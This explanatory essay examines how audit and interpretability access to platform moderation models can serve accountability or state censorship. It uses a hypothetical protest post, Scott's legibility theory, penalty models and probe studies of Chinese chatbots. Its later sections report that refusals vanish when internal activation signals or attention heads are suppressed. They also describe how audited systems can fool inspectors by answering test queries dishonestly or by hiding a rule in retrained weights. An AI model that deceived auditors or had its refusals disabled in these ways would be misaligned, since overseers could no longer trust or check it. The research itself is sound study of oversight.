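# When interpretability and audit access strengthen state control over speech

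## What does a government see when it inspects a moderation system?

Content moderation is deciding which posts a social media platform removes, restricts, demotes (shows to fewer people) or leaves alone. Large platforms carry far more posts than people could read, so they rely on moderation models, which are machine-learning systems that score each post against the platform's rules or the law. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did half of the content review at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and that the company expected the share to grow by the end of the year.

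Moderation models make mistakes, and their settings reflect choices about what people may say in public, so outsiders have reason to inspect them. Governments increasingly demand to do so. Inspection access means any right to see how a moderation system works, from reading summary statistics to holding a copy of the model. A government with such access may discover that a platform is silencing people who broke no rule, and it may also learn which of the government's critics the platform has left alone. The path of a single post shows how the same right can lead to either discovery.

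### One post from rule to appeal

Suppose a user writes: "Saturday noon, outside police headquarters. Come peacefully, bring candles. The chief must resign." The platform's moderation model scores the post 0.3 for incitement to violence. The post and the score are invented, but the process follows what platforms and researchers have described.

The score starts from a rule, which usually has a public version for users and a longer one for reviewers and models. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model for labelling content, explains why the second is longer. Policy writers try to settle every edge case in the text because most decisions fall to frontline reviewers, who are mostly not allowed to use discretion, and to models, which cannot use it. The prompt template in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has separate slots for a platform's community guidelines and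 its detailed labelling policy. Differences between the two versions can decide a case. For example, the public guideline might forbid calls to violence, while the internal version tells reviewers to assume violence whenever a crowd gathers at a police building.

Next comes the score. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how researchers at Meta obtain one from a language model. A prompt joins a task instruction, the text of the rule and the post, and the model estimates the probability that the post breaks the rule. The system counts the post as a violation if

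P(violation | instruction, rule, post) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. If the model is well calibrated, three in ten posts with a score of 0.3 break the rule and seven do not, and nobody can tell from the score which kind this one is. Middling scores also take some work to produce. Liu and colleagues found that a model which reasons in writing before it answers tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already settled the matter, so they sampled several answers and averaged them. A 0.3 from such a system may mean that the model called the post incitement in about three runs out of ten.

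A high score does not prove a violation either. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score. On average across languages, 38% of them were merely offensive, meaning they were profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group.

People choose the threshold, tuning it on test data to balance precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rule) against recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags). A lower threshold catches more real incitement but also removes more posts that break neither the law nor the platform's rules, which is called over-removal. Many systems need two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a design in which the machine decides the clear cases at both ends of the scale and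 people decide those in the middle. Suppose this platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.9, sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a reviewer and leaves the rest up, including the protest post.

Now suppose that in the week before the protest someone at the platform lowers the review threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. The rule, the model and the post's score of 0.3 haven't changed, but the post now goes to a reviewer. At Meta, one model predicts a violation, and a separate enforcement system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person (Meta, 2022).

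Human review does not reliably protect political posts that a classifier wrongly flags. In July 2022, a Cuban news outlet posted a video on Instagram in which a woman called on other women to protest against the government and compared Cuban men to rats for failing to defend the victims of repression. *Call for women's protest in Cuba* (2023), a decision by the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts, reports that a classifier flagged the video after seven days. Four successive human reviews, the last on appeal, found that it broke the hate speech policy, with a backlog delaying the process by more than seven months between reviews. The Board reversed the removal. Meta told the Board that its classifier considers only context within the post itself. Its internal guidelines required reviewers to remove a statement about a protected group by default when they could not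 tell whether an exception applied.

Users win many of their appeals. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* cites European Commission figures that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures under the EU's main law on platforms, and won about 30% of the time. Users can also take disputes to outside bodies, which overturned the platform in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, which hears complaints both about posts a platform removed and about posts it left up. Users mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, so neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole.

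### What each level of access shows

An audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its operator. What an audit can find depends on the material the auditor can obtain, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sensibly defines access by that material rather than by the investigator's office. A moderation system has roughly six levels of access. Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs, but not see inside the model. White-box access exposes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity.

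| Access | About the protest post | About its author | About the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | Nothing; at most it adds one to a total | Nothing | How often the platform acted under a broad heading |
| Rule documents | Whether the written rule covers it | Nothing | Wording, exceptions and defaults |
| Black-box queries | How the system treats it, and what changes if the wording changes | Nothing new | How the rule works on the inspector's own test posts |
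| Decision logs | Score, threshold, action, and the time of each | Often enough to find the person, because the text is searchable | Which rule staff applied, and when the threshold moved |
| User-level data | Who saw, shared and reported it | Name, contacts, location, earlier posts | Whether the platform applies it differently to different people |
| White-box access | Which features of the text raised the score | Nothing by itself | What the model learned in place of the written rule |

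Public statistics on moderation have improved. The European Commission requires platforms to publish how many orders they receive from national authorities, how many items they take down and the error rate of their automated systems. The Commission says a common machine-readable template now makes these reports comparable across platforms. But Rogers (2025), in *The need for greater transparency*, points out that platforms often report a removal under a general heading such as hate speech without citing the specific part of the policy, and disclose even less about demotion. If the review threshold fell to 0.2, removals for incitement would probably rise, and a reader of the totals could not tell whether the threshold or the amount of incitement had changed.

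Rule documents would help with half of this. *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms*, an Ada Lovelace Institute briefing from a 2020 expert workshop, observes that such documents show what the platform intends, or at least claims to intend. It also warns that publishing the detailed instructions makes the system easier to game.

With black-box access, an inspector can test the claim by submitting the protest post, submitting it again with a football coach in place of the police chief, and comparing the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) says auditors should have at least this access, partly because the evidence plainly comes from the system itself and partly because the auditor can try cases that have not yet arisen. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) objects that the results depend heavily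 on which inputs the auditor thinks of, that she cannot examine a filter separately from the system around it, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases alone.

Recent experiments suggest that both sides are right about different questions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access to the model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their size. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Across 1,650 classifiers, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the internals. Checking whether a moderation model scores posts against the police higher than posts in their favour is a similar task. In another task, the auditor had to catch a developer who answered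 a query with the model's response to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive. These classifiers were tiny compared with a platform's model, so the size of the effects may not carry over. Still, a black-box test depends on the platform returning honest answers.

Decision logs are the first level at which anyone could discover the change from 0.5 to 0.2, but they explain the 0.3 score less well. Some models write a rationale beside their verdict, but Liu and colleagues found that when training rewarded only correct labels, explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to under 50, and the models increasingly wrote rationales to fit the label. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system for catching low-quality content that exposes only the score.

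Logs can also contain user-level data even if no one asks for it. The prompt template that Liu and colleagues published has slots for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, so a complete record of the inputs to a decision would include a short profile of the user.

White-box access makes interpretability possible, meaning methods for working out what a model represents internally and how that produces its outputs. One such method, the probe, is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. For the protest post, these methods might show whether the 0.3 came from the call to gather or from the mention of the police. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run the model privately on any text, including posts from other platforms.

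*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-box and white-box access as cumulative, with each level including the one before it. That ordering works for access to the model, but not for access to information about the people whose posts it scores. A government can have either the model's weights or detailed information about those people without having the other.

### Who is looking

Cen and Alur divide auditors into internal auditors, external auditors the company hires, and third parties it does not hire. The third parties include regulators, journalists and non-profits. That group is too broad for questions about speech, because its members can do such different things with what they find.

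One line of the decision log records the text of the protest post, its score of 0.3, the threshold of 0.2, and its removal on Tuesday. Researchers would want thousands of such lines but would seldom need names. The public would mostly learn of the pattern from what researchers or auditors publish. A hired auditor can compare the line with the rule, but only within the scope set by the contract, which may be narrow. In 2012, a US Federal Trade Commission order required outside audits of how Facebook oversaw app developers' security. *Making Audits Meaningful* (Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar) notes that the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, referred in its report only to policies that Facebook had already made public.

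An independent regulator can go further and order the platform to correct the threshold, but it often starts with limited access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* gives the outside regulator as its standard example of an investigator who has only black-box access and needs the company's cooperation for anything deeper. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted compulsory powers for this reason, but warned that governments could abuse them. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues share this worry and ask for auditors whom neither industry nor the state can easily capture. They cite Russia as a place where new internet regulation served to consolidate state control.

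A minister responsible for the police would use the same line differently, to learn that posts like this one score about 0.3 and how low the threshold must be to catch them. The minister would then know what change to request from the platform. A prosecutor has little interest in the threshold and wants the user-level data to identify the person to charge, which is a proper request when a post incites violence.

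A system's principal is the person or body it should act for and take instructions from. On paper, the moderation model's principal is the platform. If the platform changes the model's threshold because of the minister's telephone call, the minister has also become a principal in practice, without any change to the published rules that would let users know.

### Telling accountability from censorship

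Access serves accountability when it exposes departures from known and lawful rules and helps correct them, and it serves censorship when it increases suppression of speech that human-rights law protects. Both definitions depend on a standard for which restrictions are lawful. The most widely used is Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty.

Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds. Paragraph 3 lets a state restrict that freedom on three conditions, which the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains. The restriction must rest on a public law that is precise enough for people to know what it forbids and does not give officials unlimited discretion. It must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. And it must be necessary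 and proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim and that the state can show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

The state would struggle to justify restricting the protest post on these terms. The Committee holds that all public figures, including heads of state, are legitimately subject to criticism, and that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army or the administration. A candlelit gathering also poses no obvious threat to public order. The telephone call fails at the first condition because it has no basis in public law.

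Platforms have more latitude than states because the Covenant binds only states. The Oversight Board applies the same three conditions to Meta because the company has voluntarily committed to respect human rights. It accepts that Meta may moderate some speech that a government could not punish, provided Meta can show that doing so is necessary and proportionate. An inspector may therefore fairly hold a platform to its own rules, even when they are stricter than the state's.

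"Lawful" in the test has to mean lawful under Article 19(3), not merely under national statute. After the 2021 protests, Cuba raised the penalties for offending someone's "honor" on social media. An inspector who made platforms enforce that provision more accurately would be correcting departures from a known rule, but would still be helping to censor. The test can also support removing a post. If the post had told people to bring petrol instead of candles, a score of 0.3 would have been a serious miss, and an inspector who found it and had the post removed would have served accountability.

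For the post as written, the important information is in one column of the log. A minister who reads that column a week before the change, when the threshold is still 0.5, learns to ask for 0.2. After the change, a regulator can use the same column to see that the threshold fell to 0.2 without any change in the rule, and can have it restored to 0.5.

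## Why might visibility to the state increase its control?

The minister and the regulator want to use the same column in the log of the protest post for opposite purposes. A theory from the political scientist James C. Scott explains how one record can serve both. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott asked how states came to know enough about their subjects to tax them, conscript them and prevent rebellion. Early modern officials knew very little. They had no common measure of land or grain, and they often could not tell one villager from another without local help. They lacked what Scott called a legible society, one arranged so that a central authority could read, count and administer it.

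### Forests, surnames and land

Scott's first example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony, where officials between about 1765 and 1800 wanted to know how much revenue the crown's woods could yield each year. Foresters sorted trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in each, counted the trees in a sample plot and drew up tables of expected growth. The tables left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and nearly every plant and animal, because none of these brought in money.

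Then the foresters changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of a single species and age in straight rows. A crew could manage the trees by following a few simple rules, and yields stayed high for nearly a century. After that, the soil grew less fertile, and storms and disease easily damaged the uniform trees.

States also used surnames to make people easier to identify. Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no permanent surname. A name like "John the miller" was enough for neighbours but not for tax collectors. Florence attempted a census in 1427, but resistance and cost defeated it. A third of households in the city declared a second name of some kind, compared with only a tenth in the countryside, where the state's reach was weakest. The Spanish governor of the Philippines had more success in 1849, when he ordered Filipinos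 to take surnames from an official catalogue. Local officials received pages of it to hand out, so in some towns everyone's surname began with the same letter. The decree's purposes included tax collection, labour service and preventing unauthorised migration. But clerks rarely recorded people's old names, so they lost track of who had owned and owed what before the change.

Land registers worked in the same way. A cadastral map links each numbered plot to an owner who must pay the tax on it. In Norway, however, several households might share a large farm, each owning a proportion of its value rather than a particular field. A cadastral map could not show this arrangement. Scott found that states usually imposed individual ownership instead of drawing a better map.

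People also adapt to whatever officials count. Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), which summarises the book, describes a French tax on doors and windows. An assessor could estimate the size of a house by counting its openings from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which damaged their health for more than a century.

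### A capacity that serves whoever directs it

Scott considered legibility as necessary to welfare and freedom as to despotism. One of his examples is the US Centers for Disease Control, which used standardised reports from a network of hospitals to identify Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. Another is Amsterdam under Nazi occupation, where in May 1941 the city's statistics office used its unusually complete population registry to draw a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The map and accompanying lists guided the round-up of the city's Jews, and the occupiers eventually deported 65,000 people. Scott stressed that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed the same people.

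He thought this capacity led to full-scale disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzania's farmers in villages, only when combined with three other conditions. First, the planners must hold what he called a high-modernist ideology, meaning great confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. Second, an authoritarian state must be willing to use its full force to carry out the design. Third, civil society must be too weak to resist.

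A moderation log gives a government visibility, but not the wish to silence critics or the power to punish a platform that refuses. However, Scott was explaining why grand schemes fail to improve people's lives, and a censor may not need to improve them. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) quotes Scott's observation that Soviet collective farms may have produced food badly but still let the state fix wages, seize grain and break the political independence of the countryside. Levy (2010) makes the more general point that Scott's planners often do learn much of what they need for administration. A moderation model that confuses satire with incitement would protect the public poorly, but it might suit a government that only wanted less criticism.

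### Moderation as a compliance function

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs a programme on platform regulation at Stanford, applied Scott's idea to online speech. In 2004 she handled a Turkish politician's demand that Google suppress critical news coverage of him. Google refused, and he dropped the matter. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, Keller (2024) argues that large platforms no longer handle speech decisions this way. Laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are turning moderation into what companies call a compliance function, like a bank's checks on suspicious transactions. Staff standardise and record each decision so that regulators or courts can review it.

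Compliance departments tend to do more than the law requires, because trouble with a regulator is worse for the company than excess caution. In most fields this does the public little harm and may help it. Few people suffer if a company deletes more personal data than it has to, but deleting more speech than it has to silences people who broke no law. Rules on speech are also harder to standardise. *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (Keller, 2022) compares the DSA with the EU's data protection law, under which it is usually easy to say whether a company should delete an item. No rulebook can settle in advance what moderators should do when a minority group adopts a slur as a term of pride.

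Her main example is the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which collects platforms' moderation decisions. Whenever a platform restricts a post, it must submit a statement of reasons. In September 2026, the database held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, filed by 367 active platforms. Fully automated decisions accounted for 43% of the statements.

Most of these statements have little to do with speech. A few marketplaces dominate the total, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, an independent compilation of the same data. The eight largest social media platforms still filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa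 and Cresci, 2026).

Each statement must fit a form. The European Commission's technical specification, *API and Schema*, lists 16 categories of violation, including "Violence", "Risk for public security" and "Negative effects on civic discourse or elections". If the platform removed the protest post, an employee or a program would have to choose one of these. The form has no field for the score of 0.3 or for the threshold. Platforms must also describe the facts of the decision in their own words, in up to 5,000 characters, but the category is the part of the record that a regulator can count.

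Keller worries that the form's menu of reasons will come to shape platforms' rules. In 2024 she pointed out that a platform could give gender-based violence as its reason for a removal but not violence based on sexual orientation. The Commission revised the form in July 2025. It dropped the label she had cited and now has a category for cyber violence against women, but none of the 16 categories mentions sexual orientation. A platform with its own rule on the subject can keep it and translate each decision into the Commission's terms, but it is easier to write rules that match the form. The menu may also fail to describe what platforms do, since the most common choice in the September count was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

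Keller makes a similar argument about performance measures, quoting the business saying that "what gets measured gets managed". Moderation staff told her they expected regulators to focus on how quickly platforms resolve complaints, because speed is easy to measure and sounds neutral. Moderators under time pressure will favour rules they can enforce with one click over rules that take several. Auditors avoid judging the rules themselves. One told her that he would never ask what the right rule was, only what process and data had led the platform to its rule.

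Keller's evidence is largely conversations with moderators and auditors. It is good evidence that companies have moved money and attention towards procedure, but weaker evidence that they have begun to remove more lawful speech. Her argument about state influence is also partly a prediction. She expects officials to influence decisions about lawful but unpleasant posts more easily once platforms treat those decisions as a regulatory matter, like accounting, instead of as outside the government's business.

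### When a platform obeys

A simple model shows what access contributes to that influence. Suppose a government gives a platform an order, and the platform would gain *b* by ignoring it. Let *p* be the chance that the government detects the disobedience and *F* the fine that follows. A platform that cares only about money obeys when

pF > b

Suppose a platform gains 2 million euros by disobeying an order and faces a fine of 20 million if caught. It obeys once *p*, the chance of being caught, exceeds 0.1. If officials can only browse the site, they might catch disobedience one time in twenty. The expected fine is then 1 million, and the platform ignores the order. If access to decision logs raises the chance to one in two, the expected fine becomes 10 million and the platform obeys.

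The model's arithmetic is the same whether the government orders a platform to restore posts it wrongly removed or to delete criticism of the police chief. In that sense, the model matches Scott's point about capacity. It also fits his description of officials in an unfamiliar community who depend on a local guide with his own interests. A platform that reports on its own conduct is like that guide, and inspection lets the government check those reports.

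Real fines can be far larger than 20 million. Under the DSA, they can reach 6% of a company's global turnover (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025, *Trading nuance for scale*), or 600 million for a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros. If the company expected a fine of that size, a one in 300 chance of detection would be enough to make it give up a gain of 2 million. The Commission need not impose the maximum, but the example shows a limit of the theory, since a state that can threaten ruinous fines needs very little visibility to make companies comply.

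The platform can respond differently to the two orders when *F* and *b* depend on what the government is asking for. If independent courts would cancel a fine for refusing to delete lawful criticism, then *F* is close to zero for that order, and no amount of access will make the platform obey. Publicity can also make refusing worth more, if users would leave a platform that they knew had deleted criticism on request. If *b* rises to 6 million as a result, the platform will refuse until *p* exceeds 0.3.

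Scott's other conditions affect *F* and *b*. An authoritarian state can keep *F* high even for orders that have no basis in law, and a weak civil society keeps *b* low because nobody punishes the platform for giving in. The same log is therefore more dangerous in some countries than in others. The conduct of Chinese companies can help test whether firms respond to pressure in this way.

### How penalties set the threshold

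A government can also influence moderation without giving any order about a particular post, by setting the penalties for mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that a post is unlawful. Call the penalty for removing a lawful post *Fo* (for over-removal) and the penalty for leaving an unlawful one up *Fu* (for under-removal). Removing the post costs the platform (1 − q)Fo on average, and leaving it up costs qFu. Removal is cheaper when

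q > Fo / (Fo + Fu)

The right-hand side is the threshold that a cost-minimising platform would choose. If the protest post's score of 0.3 is treated as the chance that it is unlawful, what happens to the post depends only on the penalties.

| Penalty for wrongful removal | Penalty for wrongly leaving up | Threshold | Protest post at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Stays up |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | Comes down |
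| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Comes down |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | Stays up |

A law that penalized missed violations four times as heavily as wrongful removals would give the platform a reason to remove content once the estimated probability of a violation reached 0.2, even if no minister asked it to.

A platform that is penalized 1 for removing a lawful post and 9 for leaving up an unlawful one removes every post that scores 0.3, although most of them are lawful. Lawyers call this collateral censorship, where an intermediary suppresses another person's speech for fear of being held liable. The platform may have no objection to the protest, and the government may never have heard of it, but the person who posted loses more from the removal than the company does. Keller argues that takedown rules in European and American law already encourage platforms to protect themselves even when this harms their users.

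Procedural rules can also discourage removal. Under the drafts of the DSA that Keller examined in 2022, a user could take a removal to an outside body. The platform would pay its own costs whatever the outcome, and the user's fees too if it lost, which works like a penalty for wrongful removal. The duty to notify the user and file a statement also adds a cost, *c*, to every removal, right or wrong, which raises the threshold to (Fo + c) / (Fo + Fu). If Fo is 1, Fu is 9 and *c* is 1, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Keller therefore expected some smaller platforms to save money by moderating less. For a large company that files its statements automatically, *c* is probably close to zero, so the liability rules matter more.

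A penalty affects a platform's behaviour only if someone can find the mistake, so the errors an audit detects determine whether it encourages the platform to remove more posts or fewer. Suppose the law sets equal fines for leaving up unlawful posts and for removing lawful ones, but auditors examine only posts that were left up, and catch 45% of the unlawful ones. Wrongful removals are discovered only when a user appeals and wins, which happens 5% of the time. The expected penalty for a wrongful removal is then one-ninth of that for leaving up an unlawful post. A platform minimising its expected penalties would remove any post with a probability above 0.1 of being unlawful, compared with 0.5 if both errors were equally likely to be detected. If the auditors sampled removed posts instead, and the two detection rates were swapped, the threshold would rise to 0.9.

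This lends practical support to a suggestion Keller made in 2022. She thought reviewing random samples of removals might produce fairer outcomes than relying on appeals, which spammers file in large numbers and which tend to come from more privileged users. A random sample would also include posts by people who never appealed.

The EU database lists only restrictions, which suits such a check, but its statements do not include the posts. Trujillo and colleagues note that nobody can link a statement directly to a particular piece of content or user. This protects users from a prosecutor browsing the database, but it also prevents researchers from finding out whether a removal was wrong.

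### What illegibility costs

Scott's critics accept much of his history but dispute his conclusions. DeLong, an economist, asked why Scott opens his book with German forestry rather than English farming, where people had learned through systematic experiment which crop rotations would sustain high yields. He also thought Scott had largely restated Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never have the practical knowledge of people on the spot. The first objection matters more for moderation, because we can learn from a collection of failed schemes how legibility goes wrong, but not how often.

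When Scott summarised his argument for Cato Unbound in 2010, DeLong replied that a state cannot protect people from local disorder if it cannot see them. Another economist, Donald Boudreaux, added that shared standards let strangers trade and exchange ideas over long distances. Scott's own essay contains a good example in support of their view. Several roads near Durham, Connecticut, are known locally as the Durham Road. If someone is bleeding in a wrecked car on one of them, the ambulance dispatcher needs to know which road it is, and the state's name for it, Route 77, is unambiguous.

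Records can also help people assert rights against the state or a company. Scott observed that once English peasants had to pay a tax, they had an interest in accurate registration because it kept them from paying twice. Later, a fixed surname helped an eldest son claim his father's land. Similarly, a statement of reasons helps the author of the protest post contest the platform's decision, because it shows which rule was applied and whether a person or a machine applied it.

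If the state cannot inspect a platform, its owners may be the only people who can. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, argue that machine learning continues the bureaucratic work of sorting people into categories but makes the sorting much harder to see. In their example of American lending, banks once refused credit to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, and anyone who looked at a map could see the discrimination. When individual credit scores replaced the maps, racial disparities persisted but became harder to recognise or organise against. People resist classification only when they know about it, and users may never find out that a platform has quietly demoted their posts.

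Scott would have agreed that companies deserve the same suspicion, since he wrote that large-scale capitalism simplifies and standardises just as states do, except that for capitalists the simplification must pay. Platforms have already made their users legible for their own purposes, so if the government stays out, only the companies have that view of them. Farrell and Fourcade say that platforms have become gatekeepers of knowledge, as newspapers are, but escape the usual forms of accountability and resist even small changes that regulators ask for. Keller, despite her doubts, concedes that platforms "can only ever check their own homework" without outside visibility.

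This objection is strong where a government answers to voters and courts. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, remarks that Farrell and Fourcade's concept seems designed for advanced, quasi-liberal economies. Where the state can already command the platform, opening the company's records to officials combines the two powers without checking either. After Scott's death, Farrell wrote in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world* that Scott's criticism was far stronger than his alternative, because the public goods that make modern life tolerable depend on the systems Scott distrusted. Farrell added that Scott regarded democracy as a check on bureaucracy but never worked out how the two should fit together.

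Letting the public read the same records as the state is a partial answer. Scott warned that legibility gives an advantage to the people at the top who can interpret the records, and an open database reduces that advantage. Papaevangelou and Votta used one such database to study 439 million statements from eight large platforms over four months. They found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions across the whole European Economic Area, and only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any that were limited to particular countries. Other researchers had noticed that X described its moderation as entirely manual in the database but acknowledged automated tools in its published reports. If only a regulator had been able to read the database, it could have made the same discoveries without anyone else knowing whether it acted on them.

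Everyone's view is incomplete, as Scott said is always the case with such projects. Trujillo and colleagues found that X filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the second half of 2025, and that its median delay over the half-year was about 31 days. A statement about the protest post could easily have arrived after the protest. It would also have revealed little about the government's part in the removal. The form offers four options for what prompted a decision: a notice under the DSA's reporting procedure, a notice from an officially recognised "trusted flagger", some other notification, or the platform's own initiative. If a minister's call had led the platform to lower its threshold, and the system had then picked out the post by itself, the platform would naturally have chosen "own initiative".

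## What can a model's internals reveal that its decisions do not?

Suppose the platform had met the minister's request less visibly, by leaving every threshold unchanged and retraining the moderation model on new examples in which calls to gather outside police buildings are labeled "incitement". The protest post would now score 0.95 instead of 0.3, so the system would remove it automatically. The log would show an ordinary removal of a high-scoring post. An inspector who noticed that scores for such posts had jumped might think the model had improved. The new rule would exist only in the training examples, which the platform could delete, and in the model's weights.

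Interpretability might uncover a rule like that. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots rather than moderation models, and much of it from Chinese chatbots, which are convenient to test because researchers already know which subjects are forbidden.

### Reading a concept with a probe

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe uses that list to estimate the probability that some concept is present, such as criticism of the police:

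p = σ(w·h + b)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. If *h* were (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the total would be 0.6 and the probe would give a probability of about 0.65. Researchers find *w* and *b* by fitting the formula to labelled examples, without changing the model under study.

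A real *h* has thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily score well without having found a concept. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained a similar probe on 48 prompts. Half were about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive, and half were matched prompts about something else. In Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, *h* has 4,096 numbers. Finding weights that label all 48 prompts correctly is like solving 48 equations with 4,097 unknowns, which is nearly always possible. The probe scored 100%, but so did a probe that separated food from technology and one trained on randomly shuffled labels, which did not correspond to any concept.

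A probe can memorise its training examples, so it needs to be tested on material it has not seen. Frank's sensitive prompts covered six subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Hong Kong. He trained the probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each subject in turn. A probe that had only memorised its examples would do no better than chance on a new subject. Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50% on unseen prompts. With the true labels, accuracy on the held-out subjects ranged from 93.8% to 99.0% in the four models whose answers Frank later compared.

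These figures are somewhat inflated. Some of the held-out subjects had only two prompts, and Frank reported accuracy at each model's best layer, chosen after seeing the results. Averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.8% in one of the four models and from 99.0% to 83.3% in another. Both averages are still well above chance, so the models seem to represent political sensitivity as something more general than a list of topics.

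### Recognising a subject and having a policy on it

Frank then gave the same four models a separate set of sensitive prompts in Chinese. Human reviewers classified the 128 responses, each of which could belong to more than one category.

| Model | Developer | Probe accuracy on held-out subjects | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 99.0% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
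| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | DeepSeek | 93.8% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 94.8% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 99.0% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

The models' probe accuracies are too similar to predict how differently the models answer. Qwen2.5-7B repeated party propaganda, while GLM-4-9B mostly gave accurate answers. A fifth model, Yi-1.5-9B, recognised political content but refused none of the sensitive prompts in English and only about 6% in Chinese, although Frank excluded it from his main results because of problems with its data.

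So a model can recognise a subject without applying a policy to it. If an auditor trained a probe on a platform's moderation model and found that the model could pick out criticism of the police, the platform could fairly reply that any competent language model can do that. To show that the model applies a policy to such criticism, the auditor would have to show that the criticism raises the moderation score.

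When Frank suppressed the signal for political sensitivity inside four models, refusals disappeared. Suppressing unrelated signals, such as the one for formality, had little effect. He concludes that post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour, mostly leaves the knowledge in place and adds a policy on when to express it. Human coding of the answers supports this less strongly than his summary suggests. Across three of the models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, 39% of answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, apparently because the signal also carried some of the model's knowledge of the subject. The effect also depended on which prompts Frank used to find the signal. When he used a broader set, suppressing the signal reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals by only about four percentage points.

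In Frank's comparison of successive Qwen models, the refusal rate on 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese went from 6% in the 2024 model to 25% in the 2025 model and 0% in the two 2026 models. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship had ended. But over the same period, an automated judge's rating of how closely the answers followed the party's narrative rose from 4.33 to 5.00, the maximum. The judge was not very reliable. In another part of the study, a human reviewer agreed with only 14 of the 43 answers it classified as evasive. Still, the direction of the change is plausible. Similarly, a platform that switched from removing critical posts to demoting them would look more tolerant in any count of removals.

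### Where recognition turns into refusal

If the policy is separate from the recognition, it may be possible to find where recognition leads to the policy. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for this point among Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads, the small units that move information between the words of a text. He identified a "gate" head in the middle layers that seems to set off a refusal, and several later heads that strengthen it.

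The gate supplied less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal, and in the larger of two tests it ranked 292nd among all heads on that measure. Frank also replaced its activity on a sensitive prompt with its activity on a matched harmless one. This closed only about 1.1% of the gap between how the model treated the two prompts, and the reverse swap had an effect of about 0.3%. He ran the swap on only ten heads, so he may have missed a stronger candidate. The evidence that the gate matters is that most of the later heads he checked contributed less when he disabled it.

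Frank tested the effect on behaviour in Phi-4-mini, using harmful requests instead of political ones. The model normally refused all 33 of the requests that people scored. Disabling the gate reduced this to 32, which is no detectable change, while disabling a group of ten heads spread over several layers reduced it to 8. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, disabling a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29.

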